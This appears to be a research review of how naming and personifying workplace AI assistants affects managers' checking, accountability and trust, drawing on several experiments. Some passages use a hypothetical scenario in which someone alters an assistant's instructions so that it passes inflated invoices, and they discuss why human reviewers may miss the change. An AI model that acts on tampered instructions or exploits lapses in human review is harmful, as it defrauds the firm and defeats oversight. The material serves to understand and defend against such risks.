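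Wiles told HCAMag that a person who finds a mistake in a spreadsheet normally thinks they made it, but someone who calls the spreadsheet Steve may come to believe that Steve made it. Wiles added that managers tend to assume their organisation would not have given them a bad AI employee. The draft calls the result an "accountability wedge", a gap between whom people blame and whom a firm can hold to account. A company can discipline or retrain a human clerk, but it gains nothing by giving an AI employee a poor performance review.

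The human Alex did not have a similar effect to ALEX-3, which suggests that the word "employee" alone is not enough to shift responsibility. In the New York Times article that The Star reprinted, Wiles explained that managers check a human subordinate's work closely because they treat the subordinate's mistakes as their own responsibility. The estimates below compare each description with the AI tool.

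| Stated author and type of firm | Change in the manager's own share of accountability | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ALEX-3, agents on the chart | −9.3 points | −0.069 |
| Alex, no agents on the chart | −6.1 points | −0.014 |
| ALEX-3, no agents on the chart | +0.5 points | +0.015 |
| Alex, agents on the chart | +6.2 points | +0.052 |

Responsibility and review quality rise and fall together, as the accountability explanation predicts. At firms with agents on the org chart, the human label was associated with more responsibility and better reviewing, and the ALEX-3 label with less of both. These managers also made about 14 points fewer costly requests for further review when the author was the human Alex than when it was an AI tool. So they didn't respond to ALEX-3 as they would to a human subordinate.

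Four uncertain estimates are weak support for a theory, though. At firms without agents on the chart, the human label reduced the manager's responsibility by 6 points, but F1 hardly changed. The shift in responsibility was two thirds as large as the one ALEX-3 produced at the other firms, while the effect on reviewing was about a fifth as large. The researchers also asked about accountability after the review, so managers who had skimmed the documents, for whatever reason, may have found it convenient to blame the AI.

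The answer options make the comparison even harder. Managers who blamed Alex could only assign points to "my team", which also covers everyone else on the team, while those who blamed ALEX-3 could assign them to "my team" or "AI system".

To compare ALEX-3 with the human arm, the researchers also re-estimated their model with Alex instead of the AI tool as the reference point. They again found an extra ALEX-3 effect of −0.084 on F1 at firms with agents on the chart, but this is the same result in another form. The model assumes that the difference between Alex and the AI tool is the same at every firm, so the extra effect has to be the same whichever of the two is the reference. The standard error is also the same. The estimates for Alex in the table are more informative because they come from a separate model that drops the assumption for Alex.

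Managers at firms with agents on the chart were no more confident about signing off ALEX-3's documents than about signing off the AI tool's, so the experiment gives little support to another possible explanation, that they trusted ALEX-3's work more. Together with the extra requests for review, this suggests that they had doubts about the documents but did not see it as their job to resolve them. Wiles gave HCAMag a similar description of their attitude.

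*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) finds responsibility moving the opposite way. Pairing an employee with AI can make the employee seem mainly responsible, particularly in morally sensitive decisions such as lending and hiring. The paper attributes this to people assigning responsibility according to how much autonomy each party seems to have. This could be compatible with the ALEX-3 result, since a job title and a place on the chart may make software seem more autonomous. Still, adding AI to a task doesn't reliably take responsibility away from people. After a bad payment, a manager might also feel less responsible for Heath Ledger's mistake while colleagues hold the manager more responsible.

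### How firm the subgroup result is

The team submitted the study to a trial registry on 6 January 2026, and the registry published the entry three days later, the day the experiment opened. The draft gives the year as 2025, apparently by mistake. The public entry, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists error detection, requests for further review, confidence in signing off, preferences about governing AI, and attitudes to adopting it. The researchers planned to analyze data from about 790 people and got 813, so they evidently did not stop collecting data as soon as a result appeared.

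The entry does not mention firms with agents on the chart. The researchers planned to balance the groups by field, by how often managers reviewed others' work and by how often they used AI, but not by chart status. The entry doesn't list accountability as an outcome either, although the draft lists it as preregistered. The entry refers to a fuller analysis plan, which is not public and could include both the chart comparison and accountability. The researchers asked about the chart in the survey before the experiment, so they were at least interested in the question early on. Without the plan, outsiders can't tell whether they chose to compare firms by chart status before or after seeing that the average effect was zero.

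The group is also small. If managers from firms with agents on the chart returned at the same rate as everyone else, the final sample included about 187 of them, or roughly 62 for each description. Some have no F1 score because they submitted no reviewed documents, which leaves about 55 for each description.

With so few people, the standard error of the F1 effect in this group is roughly 0.034, so the true effect could be anything from almost nothing to a fall of about 0.13. The estimated fall was 0.069, just above the roughly 0.066 needed for statistical significance by the usual standard. If the true effect is smaller than that threshold, a study of this size could detect it only when chance exaggerated it.

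The model may also slightly exaggerate the fall. It treats the difference between Alex and the AI tool as the same everywhere, so managers in the Alex group help set the baseline for firms with agents on the chart. Those managers scored relatively well, which raises the baseline to about 0.465, while managers at these firms who read about the AI tool averaged 0.44. A direct comparison between the ALEX-3 and AI-tool groups would probably show a fall nearer 0.05 or 0.06.

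Wiles and colleagues compared the two types of firm on 24 outcomes, counting those in the main tables and the appendix. Four differences were significant at the 5 per cent level, when chance alone would produce about one. The four overlap heavily, because F1 is partly calculated from recall, and the measure of well-judged requests is calculated from recall and the requests themselves. They amount to two separate findings, one about catching errors and one about asking for help.

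The probability of a difference at least as large arising by chance is about 0.03 for F1 and 0.004 for costly requests. The evidence for a shift in accountability is weaker, with probabilities of about 0.06 for the manager's share and 0.075 for the AI system's. The draft does not correct for testing multiple outcomes. A strict correction for just three main outcomes would require a probability below 0.017, which costly requests would meet and F1 would not.

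The researchers also did not randomly assign firms to have agents on the chart. They did randomise the stated author within each type of firm, so the comparison between ALEX-3 and the AI tool is fair for managers at firms with agents on the chart. It is still uncertain why only these managers reacted. The chart may have changed how they think about AI employees, or firms that put agents on the chart may employ managers who would have reacted anyway.

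The researchers checked whether daily AI use, working in technology or working at a firm with more than 1,000 employees produced the same pattern. None did, which makes it less likely that the chart question is just a proxy for keen AI use or company size. However, they tested each factor separately and did not test seniority, even though managers at firms with agents on the chart were more junior on average. Junior managers may be more used to having someone above them catch what they miss.

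The scoring excludes managers who flagged nothing, because they have no F1 score, but letting every document through is the behaviour a firm would worry about. In the full sample, the share of managers who submitted nothing was similar for all three descriptions, so this exclusion probably didn't hide a large effect.

### What the label combined

The experiment can't show the effect of a name on its own, because ALEX-3 was given a name, a reporting line and a place on the org chart together. "ALEX-3" also sounds more like a model number than a person. A firm that renamed its AI assistant from "Heath Ledger" to "Invoice Processor" but kept it on the org chart would learn little from this study about what to expect.

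The two versions also differed in authorship, since the manager had used software to produce the drafts in the AI-tool version but had received them from ALEX-3 in the other. People may reasonably feel more responsible for a document they made than for one they received, whether or not its author has a human name. To separate the effect of authorship from the effect of the name, an experiment would need a group of managers who receive drafts from an unnamed automated system that they do not operate.

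ALEX-3 was also described as having been on the team for six months, while the managers had "recently started using" the AI tool. It is sensible to check a new tool more carefully, because an assistant that did consistently poor work would probably not have lasted six months. This difference can't easily explain the whole result, since managers at firms without agents on the chart read the same words and did not review any worse. It might still have contributed if managers at firms with agents on the chart had seen real agents prove reliable over time.

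Comparing ALEX-3 with the human Alex removes most of these differences. Both were direct reports who had been there six months and were on the org chart. The main remaining difference is that ALEX-3 is software, although Alex was also described as a recent hire from a similar job elsewhere. Managers at firms with AI agents on the org chart reviewed ALEX-3's work less well than Alex's. This suggests that the effect comes from the combination of "AI" and "employee", although the comparison depends on the same small group of managers.

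The planted errors were ordinary mistakes, not tampering. The managers also saw five documents in one sitting and had no earlier output to compare them with. If AI-employee framing makes managers read less attentively, it should make them more likely to miss a crude alteration visible on the page. To catch a more careful alteration, they would have to check a purchase order or another outside record, and the experiment did not measure whether they would do so.

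### The researchers' advice

Wiles and colleagues recommend giving every AI agent a human owner who is explicitly accountable for its work. They also want firms to set minimum standards of review for high-stakes decisions, and to design requests for further review to supplement a manager's own checking, not replace it. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, in a summary for BCG's institute, present the challenge as fitting agents into workflows while preserving accountability and quality. They do not argue against adopting agents.

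Kropp, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg that companies may name their AI systems and put them on the organisation chart, provided they understand how this changes people's behaviour and actively manage it. Firms do this partly to encourage staff to accept AI, but the experiment found no increase in managers' intention to adopt it. A firm that personifies AI to increase its use would therefore risk less careful review without evidence that adoption would rise.

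The experiment did not test any of this advice. The case for a human owner depends on the accountability explanation, which has the weakest statistical support of the main findings. A trial could keep the ALEX-3 description and tell half the managers that they are personally accountable for its mistakes. If those managers caught as many errors as managers in the AI-tool group, the explanation would look much stronger.

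Ownership also has to match what the owner can control. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* recommends clearly documenting who can override an AI system and how to escalate a problem, and warns that employees may otherwise take on more blame than their control justifies. A company can tell the manager who signs Heath Ledger's packets to open every purchase order. But if someone in another department can rewrite the assistant's instructions without the manager seeing the change, making the manager the assistant's owner doesn't protect those instructions.

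## Humanlike agents whose reliability falls

The managers reviewed five of ALEX-3's documents in one sitting, so they had no time to get used to its work. Staff at a firm that suffers tampering may have used their assistant for months and remember it as reliable. Psychologists have studied a similar situation by giving people an adviser that starts out good and then gets worse. Some of these experiments also varied how human the adviser seemed. The researchers planned the errors and did not simulate an attacker, so the results concern personification and unreliability, not tampering.

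### "Almost Human"

The best-known of these studies is *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016). In three experiments, people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust fell less when the agent was more humanlike. The researchers call this resistance to a breakdown in trust "trust resilience".

Trust resilience is how slowly trust falls, regardless of how high it starts. Suppose people rate their trust in a named assistant at 8 out of 10 and in a nameless one at 6. After both give a run of bad advice, the ratings fall to 4 and 2. People still trust the named assistant more, but both ratings fell by 4 points, so the name added no resilience. The name would have added resilience if the named assistant's rating had fallen only to 7.

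The humanlike agents had a larger advantage when people faced more uncertainty. This makes sense because someone who can see that the advice is wrong doesn't need to rely on their impression of the adviser. Someone reading an invoice memo can't be sure it is right until they open the purchase order.

De Visser and colleagues also had the agents try to repair trust, as people do when they apologise for a mistake, and this largely erased the differences between the agents. Current language models apologise fluently when a user corrects them, whether or not they have a name. An unnamed office assistant today may therefore already have much of the advantage that the avatar had in 2016.

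A later replication casts doubt on the main result. In *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024) had 60 people guess the meaning of 96 foreign words. For each word, participants guessed alone, received a recommendation from a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer, rated their trust and then made a final decision. The agents' accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 67.5, then 50 and finally 0. Trust declined differently across agents, but the researchers found little evidence of resilience in any of them.

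The replication could have missed a modest effect. If the researchers divided the words evenly, each person saw only six words per agent at each level of accuracy, so an agent at the second level made about two mistakes. Each person also saw all four agents, and watching one fail may have made them wary of the next. Still, a firm shouldn't assume that a humanlike assistant will keep users' trust as its work gets worse.

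### Expecting machines to be perfect

The usual explanation for trust resilience is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect but know that colleagues make mistakes. They therefore take a single error as a sign that a machine is broken, while one mistake by a colleague barely changes their opinion. Psychologists call the expectation that machines will be nearly perfect the perfect automation schema. If an avatar or a human name leads people to judge software as they would judge a person, they may forgive more of its errors.

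Some evidence supports this. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites work by Dietvorst and others, who found that people lost more trust in an adviser after poor recommendations if they believed it was a machine.

Other researchers have found different patterns. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2024) tried to resolve the conflict with a simulated medical X-ray task, telling people that their advice came from an AI, an expert or a novice. In *Imperfect Automation Schema*, a short definition of the term, Rieger, Manzey and colleagues describe trust in AI as lower than trust in human advisers throughout, but say that both fall after a failure and slowly recover in the same way.

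*Advice Taking from Humans and Machines*, a 2016 brain-imaging study, reports that by the second run, participants followed bad advice less when it came from a human than when it came from a machine. This is the opposite of what the perfect automation schema predicts, which is that people are less forgiving of machines. The evidence is weak because only about 24 people received advice.

People may also feel betrayed by a humanlike assistant. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could more human AI undermine trust* argues that when an AI seems able to act on its own, people take its failures more personally and lose more trust. A manager who thought of Heath Ledger as a colleague might react this way after learning that it had been passing inflated invoices.

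The perfect automation schema also depends on people expecting automation to be nearly perfect, and fewer people may expect that now. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, nearly half of those who used AI at work said they did not trust it. If staff already expect a chatbot to make things up, giving it a human name can't lower their expectations much.

### Steady reliability and missed failures

People can also miss failures by a machine with no human features. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), participants operated a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they also had to catch any that the routine missed.

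For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were much worse at catching its failures than those with the changing one. The researchers called this automation-induced complacency.

When people only had to monitor the system, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. Complacency appeared when other work competed for their attention. Most managers who approve invoices also have meetings to attend and emails to answer, and an assistant that performs the same way every day gives them little reason to check its work.

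The experiment suggests why employees might miss tampering whether or not the assistant has a persona. The assistant has usually been consistent before the change, so its users have learned to pay attention to other things. The comparison with an office isn't exact, because a pilot watches instruments continuously, while a manager opens one packet at a time and has to sign it.

*In human–machine trust* gives another reason why a good record may make people slower to react when reliability falls. Participants estimated the proportions of colours in a display, received a recommendation and then revised their estimates. The size of the revision showed how much weight they gave the advice. They gave it much less weight when the recommendations became less accurate. When accuracy returned to normal, they gave it more weight again, but not as much as at the start. The paper's explanation is that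 people average over their whole experience of the adviser.

Suppose an assistant has handled 200 invoices correctly and then starts getting half of new ones wrong. After 20 more invoices, its overall record is 210 right out of 220, or 95 per cent. If it had handled only 20 invoices before the change, its record would be 30 out of 40, or 75 per cent. A manager who judges by the overall average would still be comfortable with the first assistant, even though both now get half their invoices wrong.

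This calculation assumes that the manager finds out about every error. If the ten bad memos look fine, the manager's average stays at 100 per cent.

People's stated trust may not fall when reliability does. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* describes an experiment in which automation became more reliable over time for one group and less reliable for another. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100, and the researchers detected no difference in these ratings between the groups or over time. A firm that asked its staff how much they trusted the assistant Heath Ledger might therefore get the same answers before and after someone altered it.

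### Telling people how accurate an agent is

Telling people about an agent's accuracy can change how much they check. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (De Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) reproduces results from an experiment by Walliser and others, in which about 160 people supervised four automated agents in a simulation of uncrewed aircraft. The agents identified targets, and participants could check the image before deciding whether an agent was right. In one version all four agents were always right, while in the other, one agent was right only 70 per cent of the time.

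Only some participants received information about how accurate the agents were. Those participants checked the faulty agent more often than the reliable ones, but the rest did not check it significantly more or trust it significantly less. This experiment measured verification directly, which most trust studies don't, but it did not vary how human the agents seemed.

The information also had a drawback. When all four agents were perfect, people who knew this checked far less than people who didn't. This saves effort while the figure is true. But if someone tampers with an assistant after the firm has announced that it is 99 per cent accurate, the old figure will discourage the checks that might reveal the change.

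People who knew that one agent was faulty also checked the three reliable ones more than people whose agents were all perfect. The researchers call this a system-wide trust effect and treat the extra checking as wasted effort. But in a firm where several assistants share the same instructions, some extra suspicion of the others would be sensible when one is faulty.

### A self-driving car called Iris

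Experiments on falling reliability usually vary an agent's appearance. In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley tested something closer to what companies do when they name an assistant. They put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, and another had a car that controlled its own steering and speed. A third group had the same self-driving car, but the researchers called it Iris, referred to it as female and gave it a recorded human voice.

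Participants drove two courses of about six minutes each. Near the end of the second, another vehicle pulled out and hit them. The researchers designed the crash so that almost nobody could avoid it and the other driver was clearly at fault. They measured participants' heart rates, and 42 students watched videos and rated how startled each driver looked.

| Average for each group | Ordinary car | Self-driving car | Iris |
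|---|---|---|---|
| How humanlike the car's mind seemed (0 to 10) | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 |
| Trust reported in a questionnaire | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Calmness in the crash | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Blame placed on the car and its makers | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Share of time spent looking away | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The middle three rows use standardised scores, where zero is about the average for everyone in the study. People trusted Iris more than the unnamed self-driving car on an overall measure that combined the questionnaire with physical reactions. The difference on that measure came mainly from how calm people were in the crash. The questionnaire alone showed no significant difference between the two cars.

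Calmness is an indirect measure of trust, and a friendly voice might relax a driver without changing what they think of the car. The researchers' measure of humanlikeness also makes their explanation hard to test. They asked how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. Someone who thinks a car is good at driving will score it highly on all of these, so it isn't surprising that the scores correlated with trust.

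The study's closest thing to a measure of checking is the time people spent looking away from the simulator. This was almost the same for the two self-driving cars, about ten seconds in a six-minute drive. The experiment gives no sign that drivers watched the road less because the car was called Iris, but both groups were distracted so little that it could hardly have detected a difference.

Participants also blamed Iris less than they blamed the unnamed self-driving car. Iris had done nothing wrong, and Waytz and colleagues argue that people blame a competent driver less when someone else causes a crash. The result may therefore not conflict with the ALEX-3 experiment, where managers at some firms shifted responsibility to the AI. The study suggests that a name, a gender and a voice can together make people more at ease with a machine that works. It did not test a mistake by the car itself,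 so it does not show how people would respond to a machine that had started to fail.

### Humanlike cues in later experiments

Across many studies, humanlike features have had small and inconsistent effects on trust. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) describes a meta-analysis in which Yee and others combined 25 studies of humanlike faces published between 1996 and 2005. Adding a face explained about 2 per cent of the variation in people's stated trust and about 2 per cent of the variation in behaviour such as task performance.

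If two groups are the same size, a difference that explains 2 per cent of the variation in trust is about 0.29 standard deviations between their averages. The average person who saw a face would then trust the system more than about 61 per cent of those who did not, compared with 50 per cent if the face had no effect. Yee and others worried that even this small difference might partly reflect participants doing what they thought the experimenters wanted.

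Carter and colleagues conclude from later studies that humanlike features affect what people say about trust more often than what they do. Humanlike features did not change behaviour in studies of a simulated bomb-disposal robot, a drone looking for potholes or an industrial robot. In their own experiment, 98 students used a simulated periscope to identify 96 ships, with advice from a system called SAM that was right half the time overall. SAM was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog.

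Some students saw SAM as a humanoid robot and others saw a camera lens. SAM's voice was flat, rose and fell at random, or rose like a question only when part of its advice was wrong. Students thought the robot picture was more humanlike than the lens, but the picture didn't affect their trust or how accurately they accepted and rejected advice. The questioning tone improved both, while the random rise and fall, which sounded just as human, did not help.

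This is encouraging for ordinary errors, because an assistant that signals its doubts helps people decide what to check. But it offers little protection against tampering, because whoever alters an assistant's instructions may also be able to make it sound certain. A manager who has learned to rely on that tone would accept the false memo more readily. Every version of SAM had a male name and a human voice, so the experiment can't show what effect those features had.

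In *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness*, Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley found that attempts to humanise a system neither made it seem human nor improved trust. The review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* describes several experiments with no effect, or with an effect only under certain conditions. In one, researchers found that presenting an adviser as human affected whether people took its advice, but only after adjusting for how competent the adviser seemed.

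How a company describes its software also seems to matter little. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) tested whether people trusted systems described in human terms more than systems described without them. The human terms were preferred 56.5 per cent of the time when they suggested that a system could think, and 47.3 per cent when they suggested that it could act on its own. The second figure is too close to half to rule out chance.

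A name may matter more when people are already reluctant to use AI. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* reports that naming an AI financial adviser made people less averse to its investment advice. Reani and colleagues, who also studied financial advice, found almost no effect from the name "David". The studies PsyPost describes used hypothetical scenarios, and neither result concerns an adviser whose reliability was falling.

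Rank could matter too, since a firm that puts an assistant on its organization chart usually places it under someone. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*, Gall and Stanton (2024) gave agents military ranks in a simplified air-traffic control game. People accepted more recommendations from humanlike agents of low rank and blamed them less. Managers might treat Heath Ledger the same way, but only 31 people took part in the study, and the ALEX-3 experiment did not vary the AI's rank.

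### When the advice is false or random

Two other projects tested how people respond to worthless or false advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, robots gave random advice on simulated life-or-death decisions. The robots introduced themselves as fallible, yet participants often changed their minds when a robot disagreed. Humanlike conversation raised trust modestly, while a humanlike body made little difference. Participants also deferred a great deal to the less humanlike robots.

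In the thesis *Do not fear your robot overlords*, people watched a video of a crime and then read a witness statement containing false details. They believed that a robot had prepared the statement, and the robot looked human, mechanical or somewhere in between. Its appearance did not change how far the false details misled them, even when the researchers drew attention to how much people trusted it. The researchers wrote the statement to mislead, which makes it closer to tampering than an accidental error would be. The result suggests that a plausible falsehood can mislead people whatever its source looks like.

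### Scripted advice and language models

Most of these agents were much simpler than a current workplace assistant. The flight simulation dates from 1993, Iris spoke from audio files, and SAM's voice came from recordings. Hapsari and colleagues set each agent's accuracy in advance. None of them could answer a question about its advice or explain away a discrepancy. A language model can do both, which might reassure a suspicious user for longer or give that user more chances to catch an inconsistency.

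Researchers have since studied warmth and humanlike style in language-model chatbots, but they have mostly tested whether people accept a wrong answer, not how trust changes as a once-reliable assistant gets worse. A 2025 study of failures by AI doctors, *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, cites the original finding on trust resilience and notes that there is little research on humanlike features and trust repair in AI health consultations.

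A recent pilot study, mainly with nurses, shows that trust depends on the particular errors an AI makes. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations* reports that participants judged 21 written cases and rated incorrect AI recommendations as less trustworthy than correct ones, even before they received feedback. Their trust fell over time in one series of cases and stayed fairly stable in another. The study did not compare more and less humanlike systems, but it suggests that professionals can sense some bad advice from clues in its content. A careful attacker would try to remove those clues.

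### When slow-falling trust delays discovery

Trust resilience would be useful after an isolated accident. Suppose that Heath Ledger misreads one blurred invoice in a month of 500, and the manager catches it. A manager who lost all trust might go back to processing every invoice by hand. At five minutes each, that would take about 42 hours a month, even though the existing check had already caught the error. If a human name makes the manager more forgiving, the firm avoids that extra work.

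The same forgiveness would be costly if the error were a sign of tampering. Suppose someone has altered the assistant so that a supplier can bill £8,400 each month for goods that should cost £4,800, and the manager notices the odd price but lets it go. If the manager would report a nameless program after two odd invoices but an assistant named Heath Ledger after four, the name would cost the firm two more overpayments, or £7,200. These thresholds are invented, and no experiment has measured how a name changes them.

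De Visser and colleagues found the most resilience when people were uncertain, as a manager would be on seeing an odd price that might have an innocent explanation.

If the altered memos never look odd, the manager has no reason to lose trust in the assistant. Trust resilience, the slower loss of trust in a named assistant, therefore has no effect.

A manager doesn't have to decide how much to trust the assistant before acting on an odd invoice. They can keep using Heath Ledger for the other 499 invoices, but open the purchase order for this one and then ask whoever maintains the assistant why it missed the difference.

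## Warm and humanlike chatbots that give wrong answers

Giving a language model a persona could make readers more willing to accept wrong answers, and could also make the model produce more of them. Researchers have tested both possibilities in experiments that involved ordinary errors rather than tampering.

### The same answer in two styles

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether a friendly style makes people accept wrong answers that they could easily check. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions and randomly assigned each person a warm or a neutral chatbot, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each person saw the chatbot's answers to all six questions, and three of those answers were wrong. People could click a button to open a Google search or use any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

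One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer is bottlenose dolphins, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants. The two styles presented that wrong answer as follows:

| Part of the answer | Neutral chatbot | Warm chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Nothing added | "Amazing question!" |
| Main text | Asian elephants, with links to sources | The same answer, with emojis and emotional words |
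| Closing | Nothing added | An offer to explore the topic further, ending "I'd be happy to dive in with you!" |

The warm version was a rewrite of the neutral one, so the two differed in style but not in facts. People rated the warm chatbot as only modestly warmer, at 5.66 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.78 for the neutral one, which was already above the midpoint.

Yazan and colleagues then estimated how much the warm style changed people's answers.

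| Chatbot's answer | What the person did | Effect of warmth (log-odds) | Probability of a result this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Agreed with the chatbot | +0.72 | 0.030 |
| Wrong | Chose the right answer | −0.29 | 0.347 |
| Right | Agreed with the chatbot, and so chose the right answer | +0.66 | 0.057 |

A log-odds effect of 0.72 means warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. Someone with a 50 per cent chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot would have a 67 per cent chance of agreeing with the warm one. The margin of error is wide, and the 67 per cent figure could be anything from 52 to 80 per cent.

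The researchers stress the result for wrong answers because it is the only statistically significant one of the three. But 0.72 and 0.66 are almost the same, so the experiment gives little reason to think that warmth works especially on wrong answers. More likely, warmth makes people a little more likely to agree with any answer the chatbot gives, right or wrong. Even the significant result is not very strong evidence, because the researchers tested warmth against several outcomes.

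People agreed more with the warm chatbot's wrong answers without becoming clearly less accurate. This was possible because each question had four options, so a person could reject the chatbot's wrong answer and still pick another wrong one. Suppose that, out of 100 wrong answers from the neutral chatbot, people accept 40, find the right answer 30 times and choose a different wrong answer 30 times. Under the estimates in the table, they would accept about 58 of 100 wrong answers from the warm chatbot, find the right answer 24 times and choose a different wrong answer 18 times. About 12 of the 18 extra acceptances would therefore replace answers that would have been wrong anyway.

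If an assistant like Heath Ledger wrongly recommends paying a supplier, the manager who approves invoices can stop the payment by choosing either "reject" or "hold". Each additional time the manager agrees with such a recommendation therefore results in another bad payment.

### Who checked the answers

People's habits largely determined whether they checked. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited web pages other than AI tools for all six questions and 63 did so for none, so nearly three quarters did the same thing every time.

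Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people opened a web page, consulted another AI tool or sent the chatbot a message. People were also no more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot's answer was wrong than when it was right. This is a bad sign for firms that expect staff to sense which outputs need checking, although these questions were hard and the wrong answers plausible.

Stated trust in chatbots mattered far more. When a person's trust was one standard deviation higher (a little over one point on a seven-point scale), their odds of opening an ordinary web page were about 15 times lower. People with high trust were more likely to message the chatbot, which is not verification. The researchers measured trust at the end, so some people may have reported low trust because they had checked and found mistakes.

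The finding that warmth did not affect checking is very uncertain. The estimate is consistent with warmth either cutting the odds of opening a web page to a tenth or tripling them. Each participant used only one style of chatbot, and checking habits varied so much between people that 199 participants were too few to show whether warmth had an effect.

Even if warmth does not affect whether people check a chatbot's answer, it can still affect what they do afterwards. Someone who searches for the mirror question may find one page that supports the answer "elephants" and another that supports "dolphins", and then has to choose between them. Yazan and colleagues think that a warm style tips this choice towards the chatbot's answer without people noticing. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when they explained how they had decided, and four of those seven held it against the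 chatbot. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test whether warmth had more influence on people who had found conflicting sources.

Opening more web pages did not make people more accurate either. The researchers had picked the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so a quick search could easily seem to confirm it. An employee checking an invoice has a better source than these search results, because they can compare it with the purchase order.

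People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, and the researchers suggest doing so to verify answers. But the benefit appeared mainly when the chatbot was right, and when it was wrong, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Knowing terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" helped people find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, even though those who knew the terms did not check significantly more often.

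### "Alex" in six countries

A workplace persona usually includes a name as well as a tone. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that varied both. The 2,400 participants, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil, chatted with GPT-4o for a few minutes about everyday subjects such as food.

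The researchers varied the chatbot's appearance and delivery separately from its sociability. The humanlike version had a human emoji, the name Alex or a local equivalent, an informal style and a varying response speed, while the plain version had a robot emoji and replied in a neutral, consistent way. The more sociable chatbot was warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style.

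People rated the chatbot, Alex, 0.386 points more humanlike on a five-point scale when it had both groups of features than in its plainest version. Appearance and delivery alone added 0.204 points and sociability alone added 0.181, so the combined effect was about the sum of the two. The full persona did not significantly change how intelligent Alex seemed or how competent it seemed at giving correct information.

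The researchers measured trust partly through a game with real money at stake. Each person received 100 points and decided how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled that amount, and the chatbot determined how much to return. People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most humanlike chatbot as to the plainest one. Further tests ruled out an average difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction.

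The persona did make people talk more, with the most humanlike chatbot receiving about 0.25 standard deviations more messages. That chatbot also wrote more, which may have encouraged longer conversations.

These are averages, and the effects may differ between countries. In Brazil, humanlike design increased people's stated trust in the chatbot, their engagement with it, their wish to use it again and their sense of it as a friend. In Japan, people who used the version with the name, human emoji and informal style, but without the extra warmth, reported less trust. They were also less inclined to use the chatbot again or see it as a friend. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues highlight no comparable pattern in the other four countries.

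The full persona significantly raised ratings of humanlikeness in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. However, trust did not clearly shift among German and American users as it did among Brazilians.

The country results need caution, and the researchers call that analysis exploratory. Each version had only about 100 users per country, enough to detect fairly large effects but not small ones. The researchers compared three humanlike versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries. That makes 108 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about five significant results. They also wrote a study plan in advance but never formally registered it because of an upload problem. The results don't give a multinational firm good reason to assume that Brazilian staff will trust a named assistant and Japanese staff won't, or that one office's reaction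 will hold everywhere.

An earlier experiment in the same project suggests that removing an assistant's name might do little to make it seem less human. The researchers asked 1,100 people in ten countries to chat with GPT-4o, which had instructions not to pretend to be human. Almost 68 per cent still rated it somewhat or completely humanlike. In judging how human it seemed, participants most often mentioned the flow of the conversation, whether it understood their perspective and how fast it replied. An unnamed office assistant that converses fluently has many of these features.

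### Agreement without more trust

The warm chatbot increased agreement with wrong answers, while Alex did not increase average trust. These results are compatible because trust and reliance don't always change together. A person may send a chatbot the same number of points and rate it as equally competent whether or not it is named Alex, but still favor the named chatbot's answer when two web pages disagree.

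The statistical model in the warm-chatbot experiment supports this reading. It adjusted for stated trust. Among people who reported the same trust in chatbots, those with the warm chatbot still agreed with more wrong answers (the effect of 0.72).

The two experiments also differ in ways that could explain the results without any such mechanism. One used hard factual questions and the other used small talk, which gave people little reason to doubt or check anything. In the trust game, people were told that the chatbot was trying to maximise its own points, so the game tests whether they expect generosity from it rather than whether they would believe what it writes about invoices.

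Changing only the description of an AI system can also affect trust and agreement separately. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed people a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. This resembles AI-employee framing more than a friendly tone does, because the system's answers stay the same. In the first experiment, people who saw the companion video believed more strongly that language models had mental capacities such as intentions. But they reported less trust in the models' output than people who saw the tool video (4.31 against 4.77 on a seven-point scale).

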